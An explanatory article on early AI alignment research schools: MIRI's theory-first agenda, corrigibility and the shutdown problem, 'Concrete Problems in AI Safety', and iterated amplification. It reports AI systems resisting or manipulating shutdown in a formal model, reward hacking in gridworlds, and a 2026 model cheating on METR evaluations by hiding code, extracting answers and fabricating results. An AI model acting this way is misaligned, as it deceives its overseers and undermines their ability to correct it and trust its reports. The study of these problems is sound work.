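# The rival founding schools of AI alignment research: concrete problems, amplification and debate, and assistance games

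## What did alignment research look like before its rival schools appeared?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The first organised research programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers studied idealised agents mathematically and later called this work "agent foundations". Around 2016 three other approaches appeared. Machine-learning researchers, most of them in industry, listed practical safety problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Paul Christiano worked on amplification and, with Geoffrey Irving, debate, as ways to supervise ordinary machine-learning systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and his group at the University of California,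 Berkeley, modelled the machine as an assistant that is uncertain what the person it serves wants.

Two researchers could both claim to work on alignment and mean rather different things, because definitions of the term vary in what they cover. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines alignment by the intentions of the system's user. At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, kept the word for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A modest program that does what its user intends meets the 2018 definition but falls outside the 2014 one.

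### Rewards and utilities

Most of the early arguments concern a utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The idea suited the field of AI, which, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, had long defined intelligence as rationality. By this definition, a machine is more intelligent the better its choices are likely to serve its goals.

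Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function, and it stands in for what the designers want.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated the gap between the two in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He took the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* and gave it an objective worth 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The objective leaves out nearly everything else its author cares about, such as not flooding the workshop, and it has no natural stopping point. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score slightly by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks, and a maximiser with spare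 resources will do so.

How closely advanced AI will resemble such a maximiser is open to dispute. Burden et al. note that reinforcement learning agents typically learn to maximise expected reward, but humans do not obviously maximise anything. Human-level general intelligence therefore does not require maximisation. They leave open whether the same is true of systems beyond that level.

### MIRI's case for theory first

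Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a friendly, self-improving AI. By 2013, as *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* explains, MIRI's main concern was that nobody had a method for making a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. It worried less that malicious people might build one, so its work shifted toward technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a discussion with a grant-maker, one speaker explains why they moved from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. A significant reason was that no one else was going to make technical progress, but other considerations also mattered a lot, such as the expectation that some strategic insights would come only from doing the technical work.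 The speaker adds that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by somewhat different reasoning, with more confidence in particular developments.

The argument rested on three claims. One was that advanced AI might arrive suddenly. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, he argued that the step from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it could be very quick. Soares, in his Google talk, expected "large and rapid capability gains" and described some ordinary ways they could happen, such as a large company buying a promising start-up and giving it vastly more hardware. MIRI, however,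 said in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that it had no strong view on exactly how quickly AI systems would become superintelligent.

MIRI also held that the techniques of the time were a poor basis for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but thought it "unlikely that such systems could then be aligned with human interests". They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator circuit. The evolved design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing alone could not justify confidence in a much more capable search process. The experiment does show that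 optimisation can produce solutions its designers don't expect, but it is weaker evidence that no amount of engineering on existing methods would be enough. The newer schools would disagree with MIRI on this second point.

The third claim, that a theory of agency had to come before the engineering, followed from these two. MIRI's model for this was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves and working backwards. No computer could carry out that search, and no program beat the world champion for another forty-six years, but Shannon had made clear what such a program would be approximating. MIRI thought alignment had not reached that stage. Even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could write a program that pursued the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Known brute-force methods use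 each hypothesis about the world only to predict observations, without examining its contents, whereas a diamond-maker would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and still find them after the model's physics changed.

MIRI therefore chose problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier. Soares and Fallenstein narrowed the list to problems that were tractable, neglected by others, specific to alignment, and unsafe to hand over to an AI. The remaining problems included how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should treat mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

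A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the post *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and thought the two would have to evolve together. In the commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype helped greatly in thinking about safety.

### An example: the shutdown problem

The off-switch problem best illustrates the style of this research. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to design an agent that accepts correction, a property they named corrigibility, and reduced the question to whether the agent lets people switch it off. With almost any utility function, an agent achieves more by continuing to run, so a capable maximiser has an incentive to keep people from switching it off. The obvious remedy is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses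 the button and a fixed amount for shutting down if somebody does.

The right amount is hard to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's normal work is worth 10 and that its programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can leave them alone, or it can give up 1 unit of value to deceive them and either lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utility for each option is as follows.

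| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With the low shutdown payoff, the agent does best by stopping people from pressing the button, and with the high one, by making them press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures are general. The agent does better by interfering to prevent a press whenever the shutdown payoff is below v − pχ/δ, where v is the value of the work after the agent has interfered (here 9), p is the chance that the button stays unpressed if the agent does nothing (0.5), χ is the value lost by interfering (1) and δ is the amount by which interfering raises that chance (0.4). The threshold in the example is therefore 7.75.

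A payoff of 10 works in the table because it equals what the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Soares explained at Google that it has its own flaw, which is that the agent calculates as though the probability of a press were zero. It will not tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build a helper program that ignores the button. Soares and his co-authors had required that any successor agents obey shutdown commands too, and they knew of no utility function that met all their conditions. They also considered an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, an idea close to the one Russell's group would develop. They judged that it would still resist attempts to correct mistakes in how it had been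 told to resolve that uncertainty.

This model involves no neural network, training data or experiment, so the result holds for any agent that maximises expected utility in the stated set-up. How far it applies to a trained system depends on how closely that system behaves like such an agent.

### From 2014 to 2018

MIRI published its agenda on 23 December 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public. By then, deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, had been advancing rapidly for about two years. Burden et al. date a new era of the field from this point, with more money, more researchers and a shift from largely theoretical work towards experiments. For 2015, the *Timeline of AI safety* lists a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI, a research laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

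The rival schools took shape in 2016. Researchers from Google Brain (Google's deep-learning group), OpenAI and Stanford published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that year. They were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley, and his group published its first paper on assistance games. Christiano was meanwhile arguing for work on "prosaic AI", advanced AI built by scaling up known techniques without new insight into the nature of intelligence. In 2018 OpenAI, where he and Irving then worked, published the founding papers on debate and amplification. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, launched the same year, and late that year MIRI announced that it would keep its research unpublished by default.

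In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and MIRI expected to spend about half its time on it. That month, in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI also renamed its older agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from the new one. MIRI described its two agendas and "Concrete Problems" as different approaches with a fair bit of overlap. MIRI did emphasize abstract questions and the newcomers practical ones, but by the summer of 2016 their subjects were no longer cleanly divided.

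### Schools and founder effects

"School" is an observer's label here for a group of researchers linked by a founding text, a shared picture of the problem, and lines of training or employment. Several people belonged to more than one. For example, Christiano wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014 and co-wrote "Concrete Problems" two years later, and Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and the debate and amplification papers. Chin, whose guide for newcomers sorts the field into paradigms, warns that the lines between them are fuzzy and that they overlap a good deal.

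The same guide points out that the field's pioneers began before deep learning took off, which explains some of the field's paradigms. Such a claim describes a founder effect. In genetics, a founder effect is the lasting mark that a few settlers leave on the gene pool of their descendants. In a research field, it is a lasting feature explained by who happened to start the field rather than by later evidence or argument. Whether the schools of 2016 freed alignment research from MIRI's founder effects or added their own depends on two tests.

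A school diversified the field if its members held different beliefs for independent reasons. The beliefs that matter most are priors, meaning a researcher's views on AI risk and promising methods before seeing the evidence. Proposing a new method is not enough, because people who got their view of the danger from the same book can easily disagree about what to do next. Researchers who agree may also have independent reasons. For example, the speaker of 2013 and Yudkowsky both favoured technical research, for partly separate reasons.

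A school left a founder effect if later researchers kept its choices without re-examining them. Persistence alone proves little, since a method may last because it works. Better evidence is whether later researchers tested the choice against alternatives, or gave new arguments for it after circumstances changed. Papers and their dates can settle part of this, but participants' memories are often the only evidence for the rest, such as why somebody took up one problem and never considered another.

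## What did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" propose, and what became of it?

In June 2016 six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed safety problems that others in their field could begin to test with ordinary methods. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also sets aside privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, which the researchers supported as separate lines of research.

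Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgements. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm because it learned from too little data or from data unlike the situations it meets later. They divided five problems among these three sources and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

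| Source of the accident | Problem | What the cleaning robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throws away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
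| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | Experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Faulty learning | Distributional shift | Uses the harsh chemicals it learned to use on a factory floor |

The paper's abstract has "scalable supervision" for the third problem, but the body has "scalable oversight", and that name stuck.

### Remedies for the cleaning robot

A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many other things to protect one by one, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" looked for general remedies. A robot could learn a penalty for disruption across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. It could also be penalized for gaining influence, which would discourage it from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence was "empowerment", roughly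 the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its future surroundings. The paper objected that this measure can understate an agent's impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes carries only one bit, because the agent can either press it or leave it alone. Penalizing empowerment might also lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove its own option of smashing it later.

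Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward in a way the designers did not intend. The robot that turns off its vision can do this because it judges the office only through its own camera. Another robot, rewarded for using bleach because cleaning normally requires it, might pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A more capable system could tamper with the sensor or code that computes its reward, which earlier theorists called wireheading.

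Amodei and colleagues suggested capping the reward, combining several rewards so that one trick is less likely to satisfy them all, and isolating the reward code from the agent. A second system could search for situations that the first rates highly but people rate badly. Designers could also plant "trip wires", weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit, and halt any system that did. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

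For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed letting the agent see its reward on only a small fraction of occasions while still judging it on all of them. A cleaning robot would then have to learn quicker substitutes for a detailed inspection, such as asking whether the room is clean and, later, checking for visible dirt. Sweeping a mess under the rug would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so the robot would have a reason not to do it. As a first experiment, the paper proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at balancing a pole, then moving on to Atari games. The proposal drew heavily on an informal essay from Christiano's blog.

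Researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration. Their remedies included practising in simulation, learning from human demonstrations, and experimenting only in conditions from which the system can recover. A drone, for example, might try new manoeuvres only when well above the ground.

For distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sought a system that often performs well in new conditions and detects when it does not. Engineers can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions, but this works only if the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same, which nobody can test without correct answers from the new setting. The paper therefore also recommended training on several kinds of data, estimating a system's error rate without labelled examples, and having the system act cautiously or ask a person when the estimated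 error rate is high.

### How a side-effect penalty works

The most direct remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. It then maximises R − λD, where R is its reward for the task, D measures the size of the change, and λ is a weight the designer chooses.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot has to carry a box across the office. The direct route earns 10 points but breaks the vase. A detour takes longer and earns 8. Moving the box counts as 1 unit of change and breaking the vase as 4 more, so D is 5 for the direct route, 1 for the detour and 0 if the robot stays where it is.

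| Weight λ | Direct route | Detour | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Direct route |
| 0.2 | 9 | 7.8 | 0 | Direct route |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Detour |
| 10 | −40 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

The designer has to choose a weight between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the robot goes straight because the 2 points it saves exceed the extra penalty for the vase. Above 8, it does nothing because the penalty for moving the box at all exceeds the reward for delivering it.

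Sometimes no weight makes careful work score best. If the job is to refit the whole office, careful work might count as 20 units of change and careless work as 24. With the same rewards, careless work scores best up to a weight of about 0.42, and inaction scores best above that. The measure can also rank the options wrongly. If D counts the objects that have moved or broken, a detour that shifts the box and two chairs scores 3, while the direct route, which moves the box and breaks the vase, scores 2. The penalty is then lower for breaking the vase, whatever the weight.

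Amodei and colleagues expected this sensitivity, noting that a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how designers describe the surroundings. They also saw that change must be measured against a baseline. A robot penalized for every change from the office's initial state has a reason to stop other people from altering anything. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still avoids this problem, but standing still is not safe if the robot is already holding a heavy box. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this comparison could also lead an agent to finish its task and then undo the result, because undoing it brings the world closer to what inaction would have produced. They suggested discouraging irreversible actions instead.

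### Why the authors kept to existing machine learning

Public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They credited MIRI with studying some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". He called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

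Amodei explained the choice more fully that August in an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn, 2016). He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but thought researchers should for now stick to existing kinds of system. He called his difference with people worried about long-term risk "more tactical". He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, learns which part of the suspicion was right and tries again.

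The framing also won over sceptics. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly disputed the long-term worries, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that doubters like Etzioni had mostly objected to how vague the subject was, and that the paper gave them specific problems they could write further papers about. He also said that several people had since told him they wanted to work on the topic. This is one author's account from two months after publication, so it is better evidence of what the authors hoped for than of how many researchers they recruited.

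The paper clearly departed from MIRI's method. It is harder to tell whether Amodei and his colleagues also held different beliefs about the danger, and the answer varies with the problem. Amodei traced his interest to his own work on speech recognition, where systems that did well on clear, unaccented speech failed badly on accents and noise. This gave him a reason to worry about distributional shift that did not depend on Bostrom's arguments. Reward hacking, by contrast, had been studied mostly in theory, as the paper observed. The paper introduced it as a generalisation of wireheading and cited the same evolved radio circuit that MIRI had used to argue for doing theory first. Amodei did not dismiss Bostrom's extreme scenarios. He told Baum that some of them would arise from problems such as side effects and reward hacking in a system more powerful than people.

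### From toy grids to language models

DeepMind supplied a first version of the feedback loop the next year. Leike and colleagues built a set of grids, no larger than ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves around and collects reward. Each grid also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designers want. They call a grid a "specification" problem if the reward function differs from the performance function, and a "robustness" problem if the two are the same.

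In the side-effects grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it cannot be retrieved. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), this route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because the stuck box incurs a 10-point penalty. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and earns 43 on both measures. Another grid has a circular boat course with arrow tiles that reward the agent each time it enters them in the right direction, so it can step on and off one tile repeatedly and never finish a lap.

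Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both earned high visible rewards and low hidden scores in the side-effects and boat grids. In a grid where the agent had to water tomatoes, both learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. In the safe exploration grid, they reached the goal only after stepping into water more than a hundred times. Leike and colleagues defended judging agents by a score they cannot see, on the grounds that real designers often fail to write down everything they want. They hoped for agents that follow an objective in spirit. They also argued that specification problems deserve priority, because a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct the fault, whereas an agent that copes badly with new conditions loses reward and so has an incentive to improve.

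Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the same grids as text to four language models without training them on the grids. The models nearly solved the safe-exploration grid. In the distributional-shift test, which moves a lake of lava by one cell, they scored between −55 and −7, where about 40 was possible. In the side-effects grid, each model's visible reward exceeded its hidden score by 6 to 10 points on average. The penalty for leaving the box stuck is at most 10 in the original grid, so if Çağatan and Zhao kept it unchanged, every model left the box stuck in well over half its attempts.

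Good scores could also mislead. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did very well on the grid that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, but it had misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked onto it.

The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures may be due to missing instructions. Çağatan and Zhao checked this on the boat course by telling the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, while the reasoning version scored 48 without that instruction. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause, although the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. Missing instructions are a less plausible explanation for what happened when they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. That reward rose but the hidden score did not improve, because the models settled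 on the first strategy that earned reward and stopped looking for a safer one. More exploration might have helped them, whereas the worry in 2016 was that learners would explore too recklessly.

### Which of the five problems lasted

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published what they called a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems*. The new list had four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers hazards in the setting where people use AI.

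Distributional shift remained prominent in it, appearing under robustness as the problem of withstanding rare and extreme events, and under monitoring as the problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data. Reward hacking reappeared as "proxy gaming". Side effects received only a short discussion under unintended consequences, which recommended agents that prefer reversible actions. Avoiding side effects remains unsolved even in a small grid world, but it is no longer the focus of much research.

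Safe exploration has no heading in the 2021 list, probably because the way AI systems learn has changed. In 2016 the most exciting systems learned by trial and error, often from scratch, and a robot that learns this way may have to break things to find out that they break. Amodei and colleagues remarked that someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a book about them rather than a tiger. Language models now learn mostly from books and other text before they act, and the ones that Çağatan and Zhao tested recognised lava when they saw it. The problem persists for robots and cars that learn while operating.

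Scalable oversight has no heading in the 2021 list either, although Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tools for checking statements that people cannot verify in a reasonable time. It became central instead through Christiano and Irving's work on amplification and debate, and through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

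Of the paper's problems, reward hacking has grown most visibly in importance. According to *SpecBench* (2026), Skalse and colleagues developed a general theory of it in 2022, proving that almost any proxy for a true objective can be hacked. The proof does not establish how often trained systems do this.

Evidence on that came from language models that write software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) credits a 2025 report by Sydney Von Arx with documenting such behaviour in realistic programming tasks, mainly by OpenAI's o3 model. Its own tests cover eight settings, five of which involve no coding. It also distinguishes reward hacking in the strict sense, in which a model learns to exploit its reward during training, from the loophole-seeking that may continue when the model is working for users and no longer receives any reward. Researchers often conflate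 the two, but training is a likely but unproven source of the later behaviour. *SpecBench* reports a 2026 finding by Khalifa and colleagues that reinforcement learning led to severe hacking when only 1% of a model's initial training examples contained cheating. *CheatBench* (2026), a test for such behaviour, cites at least three others from the same year, including *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers agents that use software tools.

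METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks can get, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails more than half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attempt failed (METR, 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

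| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos. Each way of scoring the cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter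 most for the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Amodei and colleagues had seen the same weakness in trip wires. METR also cautioned that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so its result does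 not give a fixed rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use.

### Are real accidents technical?

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the paper's basic approach, but Raji and Dobbe (2024) questioned it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared three of the five problems with real cases and concluded that failures usually arise in the interactions between a system, its users and the organisation that runs it. They call this a socio-technical view.

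They illustrate safe exploration with two fatal crashes in which people failed to use an existing safety mechanism. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver could have overridden the car's autopilot but did not, and the investigators cited overreliance on automation.

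Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects is Netflix, which was sued over exposing subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue that a company may knowingly accept such a harm rather than overlook it in the design. Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on evidence from very few patients, Watson did not adapt.

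The best reply is that an accident can have both a technical and an organisational cause. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's failed to tell a white truck from the sky. Both look like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine, and better perception could have prevented either death. The Watson case arguably supports the 2016 paper, since the system learned from an accessible substitute because the real objective was out of reach. Raji and Dobbe also left out reward hacking, where the technical account is strongest. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated while professional evaluators were examining its work. Their vigilance exposed the cheating, but developers need more than vigilance to train a model that would not cheat.

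Two parts of the criticism still hold despite this reply. Many of the 2016 remedies rely on a person to answer a question, check an action or respond to an alarm, and the car crashes show how easily that person stops paying attention. The definition of an accident also depends on what the designer intended, so a harm the designer foresees and accepts, as Raji and Dobbe suspect Netflix did, does not count as one.

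Hendrycks and colleagues partly addressed the first point. They discussed organisations that run hazardous technology reliably, such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, and conceded that purely technical solutions have limits, but the research they proposed under systemic safety consisted of machine-learning tools for cybersecurity and for decision-makers. Dobbe has continued to make the argument, first in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which had a co-author at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and then in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

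METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol raised an organisational problem of the kind he has in mind. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

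## How was iterated amplification meant to align ordinary machine learning?

Paul Christiano wanted a way to train models for work that nobody can judge reliably, such as setting a country's economic policy or guarding a large computer network. A cleaning robot's work is easier to judge, because its owner can always inspect the office properly, given time. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, trains a model to imitate a person assisted by many copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the new model. He intended it for existing neural networks and training methods, which some researchers at MIRI thought a hopeless starting point.

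### The case for starting with known techniques

In November 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic AI, built by scaling up known techniques, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, partly because people might build it. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thought, and simple additions such as memory and attention could supply the rest. He put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, and much higher if advanced AI came soon. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer.

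Nobody knew how to align such a system either. Christiano expected developers to use reinforcement learning, which is good at maximising a score that a computer can easily calculate. He imagined a company run entirely by software that had learned to maximise profit. While the software is weak, the company's shareholders benefit and the law keeps it in check. A much stronger version could also make money by extortion or by influencing governments, and no known training method would make it serve the shareholders' real interests. Developers could limit what their systems could do, but those who took fewer precautions would gain an advantage.

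Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later questioned this part of the argument. He argued that a reward reinforces some ways of thinking over others and does not become the system's goal, so well-chosen rewards might still produce a system that does what people want. Christiano agreed that a system can earn high reward without seeking it, but said nobody knew how to choose such rewards.

Christiano also thought the work could begin immediately, because the existing alignment proposals depended very little on details that were still unknown, such as the exact design of the network. Even if a detail turned out to be decisive, researchers could work on the most likely version of it. If that version had a 25% chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as fast. Having the finished AI to study might also make them several times faster, but he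 did not expect it to give them a plan if they had none.

Some people at MIRI thought the task impossible. He replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, because an argument for it has to rule out every approach anyone might think of, and no argument he had seen came close. If the task was impossible, people needed to know early, since they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Strong evidence of impossibility might also be the only way to persuade machine-learning researchers to build AI differently.

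This is a good argument for trying, even if prosaic AI has only a modest chance of arriving, but it gives no particular reason to expect success. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano judged the essay a good description of the AI that had since appeared. He had written it before anyone invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. His one regret was that he had concentrated on inventing new methods and underrated the scientific study of how trained systems behave, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work.

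### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrated the method with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person could give a quick opinion, but it might be poor, and waiting to see how each design performs would take ten years.

In the amplification step, the person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which serves more people, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these, and the person weighs the answers and decides. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict the person's final answer from the original question alone. It can then do alone roughly what the person and the copies did together. The next round starts with this better model, so the person can hand over harder questions.

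At first the model answers at random and is no help, but the person can answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help on easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones, the model learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this model produced most of the training examples.

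The copies do not have to work together efficiently, because the model can still learn from them if ten together do even 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues compared this with human organisations, which often achieve more than any individual despite problems that copies of a model would not have, such as office politics and conflicting interests.

Programs that play chess and Go learn in a similar way. They search ahead to find a better move than their network would choose without searching, then train the network to choose that move directly. But a game has a winner, so the program can always check whether it is improving. Iterated amplification has no such outside measure, so the only guide to what counts as a good transport system is how the person divides the question and weighs the answers.

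Christiano described the ideal result with a recursive definition. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", gives the answer a person would give if they could put any further questions to HCH. Each of the person's helpers is therefore a person with helpers of their own, and so on. A trained model could only approximate this, and Christiano and colleagues hoped it would behave like "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the person. The model would not contain such a team, because the training keeps only the questions and final answers, and it might reach those answers in a completely different way.

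### Why safety was supposed to survive each round

The argument resembles a proof by induction. The first model is weak and only copies a person's simple answers, so it should be about as trustworthy as the person. If the model is safe in one round, a person working with copies of it should be safe too, and more capable than the model alone. That team can supervise the training of the next model, which will be only a little more capable than the last, so nobody has to control a system far more intelligent than the best overseer available.

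The weak point is the training of each new model. Its answers might look right but serve a purpose the overseer would reject. Christiano therefore wanted "informed oversight", in which the overseer can see enough of the model's reasoning to detect such a purpose. The model must also avoid disastrous behaviour on rare questions that never came up in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model from time to time while it learns to imitate them.

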